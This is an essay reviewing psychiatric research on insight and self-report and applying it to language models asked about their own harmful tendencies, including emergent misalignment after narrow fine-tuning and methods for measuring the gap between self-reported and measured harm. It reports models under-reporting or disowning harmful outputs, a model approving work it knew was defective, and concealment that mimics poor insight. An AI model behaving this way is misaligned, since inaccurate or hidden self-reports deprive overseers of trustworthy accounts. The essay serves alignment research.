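# Does poor insight predict unreliable self-reports by language models about their own harmful tendencies?

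## Insight, egosyntonic traits and the prediction for language models

Insight, in psychiatry, is a person's awareness that they have a disorder or harmful trait, that it is a problem, and that it needs correcting. Clinicians use it to judge how far they can rely on a patient's own account. When insight is poor, they expect sincere denial and turn to relatives, colleagues and records instead. Researchers have begun to ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about their own harmful tendencies, and some describe the answers in psychiatric terms. Researchers can test whether poor insight also predicts sincere denial in language models, but only after stating that prediction precisely.

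### Traits that fit the self-image and traits that clash with it

A trait or impulse is egosyntonic when it fits the person's self-image and goals, and egodystonic when it feels alien to them or in conflict with who they think they are. Freud introduced the German originals of both terms in 1914 in *On Narcissism*.

Narcissistic personality disorder is the usual example of an egosyntonic condition. Zimmerman's *Narcissistic Personality Disorder (NPD)* lists nine features, including grandiosity, entitlement, exploitation of others and arrogance. A diagnosis requires five. A man who believes he is exceptional has no reason to find his demand for special treatment odd, because it follows from that belief.

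Obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) provides a contrast to egosyntonic traits. *Obsessionality & compulsivity* (Denys, 2011) describes a young mother, a case adapted from typical patients, who cannot stop picturing herself strangling her baby daughter. The thought horrifies her. She had thought of herself as a good mother, and she knows the thought is absurd, but whenever it comes she washes her hands exactly eight times to rinse it away. Denys adds that the experience clashes with the person's self-image, which may itself be wrong, a point that matters later for language models. For example, a miser who sincerely thinks he is generous will feel that his own stinginess is foreign to him.

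Insight is a different idea, and it comes in degrees. In *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, Żerdziński, Burdzik and colleagues (2026) highlight David's (1990) influential definition, which splits insight into recognising that one has a mental disorder, attributing one's symptoms to it, and accepting the need for treatment. A patient can do one of these without the others. The American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, grades insight in OCD as good or fair, poor, or absent. Żerdziński and colleagues rated 20 of the 80 adults with OCD in their sample as having poor or absent insight, so even in the textbook egodystonic disorder, patients do not always recognise their symptoms as symptoms. Insight can also waver within one person. Denys describes a student who hangs up his shirt fifteen times a day so that his parents will not die. Asked by a clinician whether he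 really believed in the connection, he said his rational side was fifty percent against it and his emotional side fifty percent for it.

### From self-image to missed diagnosis

Clinicians' distrust of self-report in personality disorders rests on a short argument:

1. The trait fits the person's self-image.
2. A trait that fits the self-image does not look like a fault to the person who has it.
3. Someone who sees no fault will sincerely deny the trait to anybody who asks.
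4. Questionnaires and interviews work by asking, so they miss it.

Zimmerman, in *Overview of Personality Disorders*, notes that people with personality disorders usually seek treatment because their behaviour causes them distress, not because their own thoughts and feelings trouble them. Oltmanns and Turkheimer (2009), in *Person Perception and Personality Pathology*, add that they may blame other people for their difficulties. They may therefore be poorly placed to answer a question such as "Do you behave in an arrogant and haughty way?" Zimmerman recommends also taking the history from family, friends and earlier clinicians. Oltmanns and Turkheimer want researchers to collect informant reports, which are descriptions of a person's traits by people who know them well.

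One weakness in this argument is that seeing no fault in a trait is a reason to deny having a fault, but much less clearly a reason to deny having the trait. A person who thinks well of a trait may have less cause to hide it. For example, in *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms*, about a fifth of the responses openly gave attachment to the symptoms as a reason for staying out of treatment, and one respondent simply did not want to recover. However, people who answer a survey about their symptoms have already admitted to them, so these answers don't show how common denial is. The assumption that people see no fault in their maladaptive traits is also open to doubt. In *Is Personality Pathology Ego-Syntonic?*, Sharpe (2022) found that, for most maladaptive traits, people who score high on the trait still dislike it, though less than others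 do.

People may not report egodystonic traits faithfully either. Denys's young mother is painfully aware of her thought but has told nobody, not even her husband. *Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* raises the possibility that personality traits that conflict with the ideal self-image are more vulnerable to distortion. If a health visitor asked the mother about violent thoughts and she said she had none, her answer would be false even though her insight was intact. On a questionnaire, such concealment looks exactly like a sincere mistake.

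### What a self-report can be right or wrong about

"Do you have a problem with arrogance?" conflates three questions, which are whether the person answering has the trait, whether they think it is a problem, and whether they know how others see them. Psychologists call the last of these metaperception. Oltmanns and Turkheimer treat it as a separate measure because a person can know how others see them and still disagree.

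Suppose a clinician interviews a head chef whose employer insisted on the appointment after four resignations in a year. She readily agrees that she is arrogant and says the reviews justify it. She doesn't see her arrogance as a problem, because she thinks the four who left were not good enough. She expects the kitchen staff to call her a tyrant, and when interviewed separately, they do describe her as arrogant and tyrannical. The restaurant is close to failing because nobody will work there.

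She knows that she is arrogant and that others see her that way, but she does not recognize that her arrogance is a problem. On a questionnaire, she will report being arrogant but will not report that her personality causes difficulties at work. Her case is plausible, since *Emerging adult reactions to labeling regarding age-group differences in narcissism and entitlement* cites evidence that narcissistic people often call themselves arrogant and would like to be more so.

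The pattern can differ between traits in the same person. The chef says she never takes credit for her juniors' dishes, but three juniors can name dishes for which she did. On that trait she lacks the first part of insight, which is recognizing that she has it. Some clinical instruments allow for this variation. The Scale to Assess Unawareness of Mental Disorder, one of several that *Removing Compliance* (Curk, Gurbai and Freyenhagen, 2020) reviews, lists 17 symptoms, and the assessor rates awareness separately for each one that applies. "Poor insight" is therefore a rough label unless it specifies what the person has poor insight into, and in which respect.

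### Asking a language model about itself

A language model's training history affects what it produces when someone asks about its character. *llms roleplay characters*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the first stage, pretraining, in which the developer trains a network on an enormous amount of internet text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The resulting base model can continue almost any text in the voice of almost any writer, but it has no settled voice of its own.

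Developers then train it towards one character. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts how OpenAI used rankings of a model's responses and reinforcement learning (training that rewards preferred outputs) to make the responses more like those of a helpful assistant, which led to ChatGPT. The early assistant character was sparsely defined, and OpenAI and its rivals have since developed it further. A persona is the character a model's outputs express in a given context, and the assistant is the persona users normally meet. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, have a similar theory of assistants, the persona selection model, and they leave open whether anything outside the assistant persona also steers behaviour.

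Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset to change what it does, but it can change more than the developer intended. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Owain Evans, director of the research group TruthfulAI, describes to Qureshi a case in which a small amount of bad code shifted a GPT model towards bad behaviour in general. Evans thinks this most likely happened because the model had taken on a different role.

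A model answers a question about itself the way it continues any other text, by producing a likely answer in the voice of whichever persona is active. It does not consult a log of its past conversations unless someone supplies one. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) asked models to assess their own harmfulness without showing them any examples of it, so a correct answer had to come from something that training had left in the network. Models without the harmful fine-tuning rated their own misalignment at 0.04 on average, close to zero. That figure alone is not evidence of insight, because an assistant that always describes itself as harmless would also be correct as long as it was harmless.

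The format of the question varies as well. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) uses four, which it labels decision, numerical, language and Likert (a graded rating scale). More important than the format is which question the researcher is putting, and the distinctions that apply to the chef apply here:

| What the speaker may or may not know | Question to a patient | Question to a model | Evidence to compare with the answer |
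|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the trait is present | Do you take credit for other people's work? | How often do you recommend risky investments? | Colleagues' reports; the model's answers to many prompts |
| Whether it is a problem | Does that do any harm? | Is such advice harmful? | A clinician's judgement; a written standard for harm |
| How others see it | What would your colleagues say? | What harm score would a reviewer give your answers? | The colleagues' descriptions; the reviewer's scores |

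Two papers have applied clinical terms to different failures in language models. *Whose Psychiatry Was Summoned?* (2026) discusses Eleos AI Research's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, gave largely consistent reports of which tasks it preferred, but that among harmless tasks these reports only weakly predicted which ones it chose. The paper likens this mismatch to anosognosia, in which patients are unaware of their own deficit, such as a paralysed limb. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) rejects that term for its own case, in which a model recorded a defect in a piece of work and then approved the work as sound, because the model had registered the defect. It prefers anosodiaphoria, a lack of concern about a deficit that the patient does recognise, but disclaims any suggestion that models have feelings. Neither case involves a harmful tendency, meaning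 a measurable disposition to produce harmful outputs or actions across many prompts, but they suggest that a model's self-report, like a patient's, can be wrong about whether a problem exists or whether it matters.

### The prediction

To carry the clinical argument over to models, one needs a number for how far a self-report falls short. A researcher can measure harm from outside, for instance as the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, and then get the model's own estimate of that share, so that both figures lie between 0 and 1. The reporting gap is the difference:

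reporting gap = measured harm − self-reported harm

A model that answers 40% of the prompts harmfully and puts its own figure at 0.1 has a gap of 0.3. It under-reports. If it puts the figure at 0.6, the gap is −0.2 and it over-reports. The prediction is then:

*The poorer a model's insight, the larger its reporting gap on harmful tendencies.*

Researchers have to compare models with similar measured harm. A model at 0.05 cannot under-report by more than 0.05, however poor its insight, whereas a model at 0.8 can under-report by as much as 0.8. If researchers pool the two, the more harmful model may well show the larger gap for this reason alone. At a given level of harm, the prediction fails if models with poor insight show gaps no larger than those of models with good insight. A large gap does not establish poor insight, since a model that conceals what it represents about itself would show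 the same gap.

The wording of the question also affects how a low self-estimate should be interpreted. A low answer to "How harmful are you?" may mean that the model has no representation of giving risky financial advice, or that it represents the advice well enough but does not class it as harmful. The chef, for example, would score low on "How harmful is your management style?" and high on "How often do you shout at staff?"

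Defining insight as the absence of the gap makes the prediction circular. "Poor insight" then means under-reporting, so the prediction becomes that models which under-report will under-report, and no experiment could count against it.

Psychiatry has come close to this mistake. Curk and colleagues show that patients score higher on the main insight scales if they accept the clinician's view of their condition, and that most of these scales also count compliance with treatment. On one schizophrenia scale, a patient who denies ever having been ill but takes the medication gets a better insight rating than one who denies it and refuses the medication. If a scale partly measures agreement with the clinician, a finding that low scorers disagree with their clinicians partly follows from how the scale is scored.

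The version of the prediction worth testing is that a speaker who fails to see certain conduct as a problem will, for that reason, also fail to report engaging in it. This treats as separate two failures that the definition of insight combines. The link between them is the doubtful step in the clinical argument, and it could be false for people, models or both. Testing it in models requires a measure of insight that does not reuse the self-rating being compared with behaviour, such as whether a model recognises the same kind of harm in another model's answers.

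## How well self-report holds up in patients with poor insight

If the clinical argument is right, patients with worse insight should describe themselves less accurately. Schizophrenia allows the most direct test because poor insight is common and clinicians can rate the severity of the same illness that patients are rating. But schizophrenia is not the usual example of an egosyntonic condition (one that fits the patient's self-image), so the results bear only on the general claim that poor insight makes self-reports less accurate. The evidence on egosyntonic traits comes mostly from research on narcissism.

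### Schizophrenia

Lysaker, Weiden and colleagues (2022), in *Impaired insight in schizophrenia*, reanalysed data on 1,431 patients from CATIE, an American trial of antipsychotic drugs that ran from 2001 to 2004. Clinicians had rated each patient's lack of insight from 1 (absent) to 7 (extreme). Physicians had also rated how severe each patient's illness was, and the patients had rated its severity themselves. The averages at the start of the trial were:

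| Lack of insight | Patients | Severity according to physicians | Severity according to patients | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (absent) | 309 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 (minimal) | 258 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 (mild) | 387 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 4 (moderate) | 339 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 (moderate-severe) | 80 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 6 or 7 (severe or extreme) | 58 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Average patient and physician ratings differ widely only in the last two rows, which cover 138 people, or about 10% of the sample. These patients rated themselves the least ill of any group, although their physicians rated them the most ill. For the other 90%, the two averages are within about half a point of each other. Clinicians had found at least mildly impaired insight in 60% of the sample, so most patients with impaired insight were in groups whose average ratings roughly matched their physicians'.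 Lysaker and colleagues conclude that poor insight seldom threatens the validity of self-report.

Matching averages are limited evidence of accurate self-report, because patients who rate themselves too high can cancel out patients who rate themselves too low. Also, as insight declines over the first four rows, the physicians' average rating rises by half a point while the patients' stays flat, so the patients' averages did not reflect whatever the physicians were responding to.

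The patients with severely impaired insight were also more ill, which left them more room to under-report. A second analysis therefore compared patients with the same symptom score. Those with an insight rating of 5 or worse rated their own mental health 8.6 points better than other patients rated theirs, on a questionnaire with a standard deviation of 11.7. Among mildly and moderately ill patients, self-reported mental health fell by 2.6 points for every 10 additional points of symptoms. Among the most symptomatic patients, it was unrelated to symptom severity.

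Some of the more cheerful answers may be accurate. Patients with the worst insight scored 2.1 on a depression scale, compared with 5.0 for patients with full insight. A man who doesn't believe he has schizophrenia has one less reason to despair, so he may be right when he says he feels well.

The comparison between physicians and patients may also be partly circular. Lysaker and colleagues do not say whether the same clinician rated both insight and severity. If so, a clinician who thinks a patient is very ill, and hears the patient deny it, has reason to lower the patient's insight rating, so the disagreement would contribute to the low insight score. Even with two clinicians, the measures overlap because a patient who denies having a disorder is unlikely to call it severe. This is a milder form of the circularity that Curk and colleagues found in insight scales.

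The 10% figure may also be too low for patients in general. Everyone in CATIE had agreed to join a treatment trial, and people who are certain that nothing is wrong with them have little reason to sign up. The drug company Alkermes funded the reanalysis and employed three of its five authors at the time.

Patients with poor insight may answer questions about particular symptoms more reliably than a question about how ill they are. *Awareness of illness moderates self-assessment of psychotic symptoms* (de Filippis, 2022) compared self-reports with clinicians' ratings in 159 patients with psychotic disorders. The patients completed CAT-Psychosis, a computerised symptom questionnaire that chooses each question based on earlier answers, and clinicians rated them on a standard psychiatric scale. The correlation between self-reports and clinicians' ratings was .62 in the half of patients with higher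 insight and .41 in the half with lower insight.

That is a considerable loss of accuracy. But clinicians rated the two halves as about equally ill, and the halves did not differ significantly in how much psychosis they reported, so the patients with lower insight were not reporting fewer symptoms on the whole. Some reported more than their clinicians saw and some reported less. The clinical argument predicts error towards denial, but the errors in this sample mostly had no consistent direction. The lower half could still include a group of patients who denied their symptoms. If insight was distributed as it was in CATIE, only about a fifth of that half would have had the severe impairment at which Lysaker and colleagues found the large gap.

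A patient's awareness also varies with the subject. *Insight into cannabis use disorder in people with psychotic disorders* studied 62 people with both conditions and found only a modest relationship between insight into one and insight into the other (a rank correlation of .26). Insight into psychosis had almost no relationship with awareness of the harm cannabis was doing (.08, not statistically significant), so a patient who denies being psychotic can still recognize that harm. *Metacognitive awareness of cognitive problems in schizophrenia* distinguishes patients' awareness of difficulties with thinking from their awareness of hallucinations and delusions, and notes that researchers have largely neglected the former.

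A clinician's single insight score averages over such differences, and its meaning can vary between studies. Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues (2025), in *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis*, reviewed 29 studies of insight scales and found that researchers define and measure insight so differently that their results are hard to compare.

### Do narcissists know that they are narcissistic?

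Psychologists have two competing views about whether narcissists know they are narcissistic. On the "ignorance" view, narcissists do not realise that they are arrogant or entitled, and they assume that everyone else shares their high opinion of them. On the "awareness" view, they know that they have these traits and that others think less of them than they do themselves. On both views, narcissists think highly of themselves and have a reputation for narcissism. The views differ on whether narcissists will call themselves arrogant and on how they will say other people see them.

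Researchers tested the two views against each other in three studies. They called anyone who scored high on a measure of narcissism a "narcissist", whether or not that person had a disorder.

In the first study, 201 American undergraduates filled in a short version of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, the most widely used questionnaire on the trait. They rated their own personalities and then talked to a stranger for five minutes, after which each rated the other and guessed how the other had rated them. They also named people who knew them well, guessed how those people would describe them, and let the researchers ask those people. The second study followed 110 students who met weekly in small groups through a semester and rated one another in the first and last weeks. In the third, 274 Air Force recruits rated themselves and their peers just after six weeks of living and training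 together, and guessed how their peers had rated them. The recruits' narcissism scores came from a clinical interview.

The table gives the correlation between a person's narcissism score and each of how arrogant they say they are, how arrogant they think others find them, and how arrogant others actually find them. For the recruits, the ratings cover narcissistic traits in general.

| Sample | Own rating | Guess at others' rating | Others' rating |
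|---|---|---|---|
| Students and people close to them | .26 | .24 | .26 |
| Students at the end of a semester | .37 | .29 | .36 |
| Air Force recruits | .29 | .33 | .31 |

The figures in the first two columns are about as large as those in the third, but the ignorance view predicts they would be near zero. The more narcissistic students even expected the strangers to find them arrogant after five minutes, but the strangers did not.

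They were much less accurate about their good qualities. In the first study, students with higher narcissism scores thought themselves more intelligent (.31), but the people close to them did not (.01). The students' guesses about what those people thought fell in between (.13), so they had noticed that others did not fully share their opinion but underestimated the disagreement. The gap was larger in the second study. By the end of the semester, group members rated the more narcissistic students as clearly less intelligent (−.65), while those students expected a roughly average rating (.06). Across all the traits in the first study, narcissism went with overrating oneself more than with overrating one's reputation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

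A correlation of about .3 is modest, and it only shows how people compare with each other. Narcissistic people tended to rate themselves as more arrogant than other people rated themselves, but they may still not have thought they were very arrogant. In the two student studies, the narcissism score was also a self-report, so a narcissist who denied everything would have scored low and not been counted as a narcissist. An interviewer scored the recruits and a second psychologist checked the ratings, but interviewers also depend on what people tell them, and many of the recruits scored zero. The best answer to this objection is that peers and friends agreed that the people who admitted to arrogance were arrogant, though this doesn't show how many arrogant people didn't admit to it.

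Even a very blunt question gets some honest answers. In 11 studies with 2,250 participants, Konrath, Meier and Bushman (2014), in *Development and Validation of the Single Item Narcissism Scale (SINS)*, asked people how far they agreed with the statement "I am a narcissist", and explained that the word means egotistical, self-focused and vain. Answers correlated with scores on longer narcissism questionnaires, at .40 in the first study, which had 110 students. This correlation would not appear if narcissists generally denied the trait.

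Most participants rejected the label. In one sample of 200 adults, half chose the lowest of five points and 1% chose the highest. But the people who accept it may not be typical narcissists. In the first study, those who agreed more strongly also reported more shame, guilt and fear, whereas people who scored high on the longer inventory did not. Konrath and colleagues think their question measures the more fragile side of narcissism. The clinical argument is about smug, untroubled narcissists, who might be less ready to say yes.

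Few of these participants were patients. In *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview*, Baggio, Iglesias and colleagues (2022) studied 123 outpatients in Geneva whose doctors had referred them for assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, borderline personality disorder or trouble regulating emotion. Clinicians interviewed the patients without having seen their questionnaires and diagnosed narcissistic personality disorder in 11. The diagnosis correlated with three questionnaire scores at .30 to .50, and Baggio and colleagues advise caution in using the questionnaires to screen for the disorder.

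The raw scores are more informative about denial. On a 13-item version of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, patients with the diagnosis agreed with an average of 8.0 narcissistic statements and the other patients with 3.1, a difference of about two standard deviations. The correlation between score and diagnosis is only .50, partly because so few patients had the diagnosis, which lowers this kind of correlation however large the difference between the groups. This is only part of the explanation because the score correlated no better (.45) with the number of diagnostic criteria a patient met. Still, patients who sincerely denied their narcissism would not have agreed with more than twice as many narcissistic statements as the other patients. With only 11 cases, the size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction is hard to reconcile with general denial.

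### Do people like their own maladaptive traits?

Narcissists might admit to arrogance because they see nothing wrong with it. Several researchers have tested this by asking people whether they like their maladaptive traits, whether the traits cause them problems, and whether they would rather be different.

Miller, Sleep and colleagues (2018), in *Personality Disorder Traits*, asked 328 people these questions. Those with more of a trait tolerated it better than others did but still disliked it. They believed it caused them problems and were interested in having less of it. People who liked a trait more, or thought it less harmful, wanted to stay closer to their current level.

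Sharpe has the most detailed figures, from 401 American adults recruited online, of whom 31% screened positive for a possible personality disorder. They rated how much they liked each trait in themselves from 1 (strongly dislike) to 7 (strongly like), which makes 4 the neutral point. About a week later they filled in a separate questionnaire that measured the traits. Sharpe compared people at least one standard deviation above average on a trait with everyone else:

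| Trait | Liking among high scorers | Liking among everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiousness | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Deceitfulness | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Manipulativeness | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Grandiosity | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Withdrawal | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| Eccentricity | 5.3 | 3.7 |

Anxious people dislike anxiety more than other people do, as expected of an egodystonic trait, while eccentric people like being eccentric. Grandiose and manipulative people slightly dislike these traits in themselves, but view them much more favorably than other people do, so the clinical premise is exaggerated but partly true for them. It may hold for the most extreme cases, since the few participants who named grandiosity or manipulativeness as the trait that dominates their lives gave it an average rating of 4.6. However, only 11 people named any antagonistic trait, too few to establish whether it does.

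Sharpe's method also leaves out some of the people who matter most here, those who don't recognise their own traits. Participants chose "N/A" for any trait they did not think they had. A woman could agree with many of the grandiose statements on the questionnaire but reject the label "grandiose", and so contribute no liking score. The average liking scores therefore describe only people who recognise the trait in themselves.

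The meaning of a rating just below neutral is also open to dispute. In an interview with PsyPost, a psychology news site, a similar earlier study's lead author gave two possible explanations. One was that people with these traits don't see how problematic the traits can be, so they rate them closer to neutral.

Questions about harm help decide between the readings. Sleep, Lynam and Miller surveyed 497 American adults, about half of whom screened positive for a personality disorder. Sharpe reports that people with more of a trait also said it caused them more trouble at work and with other people, with high correlations (.73 to .80). This held for antagonism, the group of traits that includes grandiosity, deceit and manipulativeness. But people higher in antagonism also saw more benefits in it (.51), and this correlation was much weaker for negative emotion (.21).

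Dolan (2021), *New psychology research suggests people have more insight into their personality impairments*, quotes a participant who admitted that antagonism had sometimes damaged personal relationships, but added that in a competitive workplace it often led to promotions and new accounts. Unlike the head chef in the earlier example, who sees no harm in her arrogance, this participant sees the harm and has decided that the benefits outweigh it.

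Few people in the survey wanted to become less antagonistic. Only 9% wanted a meaningful change in their level of antagonism, compared with 47% for negative emotion, and nearly a quarter of that 9%, about ten people, wanted to become more antagonistic. That is too few to carry much weight, but other research has similar findings. People usually want to change the personality traits they fall short on. But *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* summarises research that found no correlation between how narcissistic people are and whether they want to change that. The research also found that people higher in Machiavellianism, a cynical and manipulative style, are keener to increase it.

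Many people high in antagonistic traits therefore have fair insight into those traits, except that they don't recognize that the traits need correcting. The same pattern occurs in anorexia. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, 2017) describes patients who value their disorder and are therefore reluctant to recover.

### The case for distrusting patients

Clinicians who distrust self-report can cite the poor agreement between patients and informants. *Concordance between patients and informants on the personality disorder examination* compares separate interviews with 105 outpatients and with people who knew them. The median agreement on whether a patient had a given personality disorder was −0.01, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.36 when the researchers compared degrees of a disorder instead of yes-or-no diagnoses.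 The informants also reported many symptoms that the patients had not.

Overall, though, the informants described less pathology than the patients did, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the patients were denying their faults. The researchers also found no evidence that patients had tried to make themselves look good. Some of the disagreement must come from the informants, who cannot see a patient's private thoughts and may be fond of the patient. Poor agreement is a good reason to interview both patient and informant, but it does not show which of them is wrong.

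Experts describe the evidence on narcissism and psychopathy differently. Sleep and Miller told Dolan that people's self-reports agree reasonably well with those of partners, friends and relatives. Sharpe, summarising earlier studies, calls the correlations small to medium, and adds that people's self-ratings correlate much more strongly with their guesses about how others see them. This is a problem for the awareness view, because people who seem to know their reputation may largely be assuming that others agree with them. They cannot only be doing that, because in the same studies their guesses predicted informants' descriptions better than their self-ratings did. A clinician without an informant could therefore learn something by asking the patient what an informant would say.

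Informants' reports also sometimes predict outcomes better than self-reports do. Oltmanns and Turkheimer report that peers' descriptions of Air Force recruits predicted who would leave the service early better than the recruits' own descriptions did. Recruits who admit to being difficult may still not grasp how difficult they are, and discharge depends on the degree.

The samples are the most serious weakness in the case for self-knowledge. Students, recruits and online volunteers supplied most of the evidence on narcissism and on whether people like their traits. Baggio and colleagues' sample included 11 patients with narcissistic personality disorder. In schizophrenia, self-reports were badly inaccurate only in the worst tenth of the sample, and a study of students would contain few people with comparably severe narcissism. Self-knowledge might also fail in the most severe cases of personality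 disorder. Nobody has studied enough patients with severe narcissistic personality disorder, along with people who know them, to test this.

### Which question patients fail

*Reconsidering the Ego-Syntonicity of Personality Disorder Traits*, by Hart, Breeden and colleagues, comes closest to testing the doubtful step in the clinical argument, that if a trait fits a person's self-image, the person will deny having it. The researchers measured five personality disorder traits in 343 people recruited outside clinics and asked them to imagine taking part in a study. In one version, they would benefit from giving the experimenter the impression that they had personality problems, and in the other they would benefit from seeming healthy. People with more of a trait conveyed more of it in both versions.

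Hart and colleagues take this as support for the traditional view, since people presented themselves in a way that matched their self-image. That seems right, and it undermines the rest of the argument, because these participants displayed their traits even where this would count against them. They had nothing real at stake. A parent facing a custody assessment might answer differently, but would be concealing the trait rather than failing to see it.

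People with personality problems are better at reporting whether they have a problematic trait than is commonly assumed. They err most about qualities they are proud of, so a narcissist's account of his intelligence deserves more suspicion than his account of his arrogance. Patients with severely impaired insight into schizophrenia are the clearest exception, though part of their apparent error comes from asking them how ill they are when they do not think they are ill. Narcissistic people know that others see them less favorably than they see themselves, but they underestimate the gap.

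Patients with poor insight are most often wrong about whether the trait is a problem, and even then many acknowledge the harm and deny only that they should change. If a clinician asks such a patient "Do you need to change?", the patient may well say no. "Do you think you deserve special treatment?" is a better question, because a patient who believes he deserves it has no reason to hide the belief.

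## Measuring the gap between what models say and what they do

Clinicians can check a patient's account only against their own impressions and the memories of people who know the patient. Language model researchers can do better, because they can give a model hundreds of prompts, repeat each one as often as they like, and count the harmful answers. They can also question the model about itself in a fresh conversation each time, so that no answer influences the next. But some choices in how they make these two measurements can create a gap between the model's self-reports and its behavior, or hide one.

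### Measuring conduct

To measure a harmful tendency, researchers give a model prompts that might draw out harmful answers and have a second model, the judge, score each answer against a written standard. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* used 350 questions on stereotypes, dangerous advice and sensitive social topics. The judge scored each answer from 1 (fully harmless) to 5 (highly harmful), and measured harm was the share of answers that scored above 3. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* used 320 prompts and a similar scale, but rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The two papers therefore measure different quantities, and a model whose answers all scored 3 would have a measured harm of 0 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

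Repeated sampling makes a bigger difference. Models produce text partly at random, so a model can answer the same prompt harmlessly nine times and harmfully the tenth. The 320-prompt study collected ten answers to each prompt and kept only the most harmful one. If a model has a one in ten chance of answering any given prompt harmfully, the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. A model that puts its own rate at 0.1 is exactly right about a typical answer, but its reporting gap against the worst-of-ten figure is about 0.55. Worst-of-ten scores help show what harmful things a model might occasionally do, but they exaggerate under-reporting unless the model is also asked about its worst answer in ten.

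Judge models can also be wrong. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three judge models rate the same kinds of answers on five traits, and the two sets of ratings agreed moderately (an average correlation of .51). On one trait, responsiveness to the user, the models' self-ratings correlated .53 with the judge models' ratings but only .18 with people's. That difference was barely significant (p = .04) and came from one test on 25 models. If it is real, a researcher using only judge models would have concluded that self-reports of responsiveness were fairly accurate. A judge model may be biased if its training resembles that of the model it is scoring.

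### Asking the model

In the simplest format, the model picks one of two words to describe itself, such as "harmless" or "harmful". Researchers can also ask for a number or a position on a rating scale. A less direct method assigns a language to each trait and has the model answer an unrelated question in the language of the trait that fits it. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* averaged the results of these four formats into one score. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* added a choice between descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned (safe and well-intentioned) and one clearly misaligned. Each model was asked 150 times which system it more closely resembled, and its score was the share of trials in which it chose the misaligned one.

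All these scores run from 0 to 1, but they don't estimate how often a model does harm. A model that answers 30% of prompts harmfully may still resemble the aligned description more closely. If it chooses that description every time, its self-report score is 0 and its reporting gap is 0.3, even though its answer was defensible.

To measure the gap, researchers can ask a model to predict how often it will behave in a certain way. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) described situations to models and asked them to predict, for example, how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The prediction and the measured rate are on the same scale, so a gap between them is an error in the prediction.

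Even a very consistent self-report can depend on how the questions are asked. Contreras asked each model the same 300 questions 30 times, and the models' profiles were almost identical across runs. But the models' rankings based on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings based on short scenarios about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −.07). That a model answers one type of question consistently is therefore poor evidence that its answers are accurate.

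### Gaps, ranks and missed models

The reporting gap, measured harm minus self-reported harm, shows how far one model's estimate falls short. Researchers with several models can also ask whether the more harmful ones report more harm. Spearman's rank correlation measures this by comparing the order of the models on the two measures and ignoring the distances between them. For n models without ties, it is

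ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. It runs from −1, when one order is the reverse of the other, to 1, when they are identical.

A developer who investigates only models that report harm above some threshold may care more about a third measure, the miss rate. This is the share of models with measured harm above the threshold that report harm at or below it.

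The three measures can give very different impressions of the same data. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Measured harm | Self-reported harm | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The models rank in the same order on both measures, so every d is 0 and the rank correlation is 1. The average gap, however, is 0.375. With a threshold of 0.3, the screen should catch B, C and D, but their self-reports are all 0.20 or lower, so it misses all three, a miss rate of 100%.

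The self-reports still contain useful information, since a self-report threshold of 0.075 would separate A from the other three models. But choosing that threshold requires the measurements that the self-reports were meant to replace, and it may not work for a fifth model. Four models are also a small sample, as two unrelated rankings of four would match perfectly one time in 24.

A small average gap can be just as misleading. If all four models reported 0.5, the average gap would be zero, because A and B would over-report by as much as C and D under-report. The self-reports would not distinguish the models, and the screen would flag all four. The average patient and physician ratings in the schizophrenia trial could conceal errors in the same way.

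How to interpret a published result therefore depends on the measure it uses. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* found a rank correlation of .79 between harm and self-assessment across 15 versions of GPT-4.1 models, most of them deliberately fine-tuned. That correlation is compatible with a small gap or a large one. It also matters whether a correlation compares different models or different situations within one model. Model D might correctly report more harm than the other three and still be unable to predict which prompts will elicit it.

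### Looking for a separate measure of insight

Testing the prediction also requires measuring insight separately from the self-report. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* includes several tests that might do this.

One test is output recognition. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers beside an artificial alternative and asked which it would be more likely to produce. A model with good insight should choose its own answer even when that answer is harmful. But a model that describes itself as harmless is likely to reject the harmful option for the same reason that it gives itself a low harm score, and the harmful fine-tuned models that identified as aligned did mostly disown their harmful answers. The test may therefore only be repeating the self-report. It is also unclear how well models can recognise their own writing. Blandfort and Pawar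 cite two studies that found better-than-chance recognition and a third that found that ten models rarely recognised their own writing.

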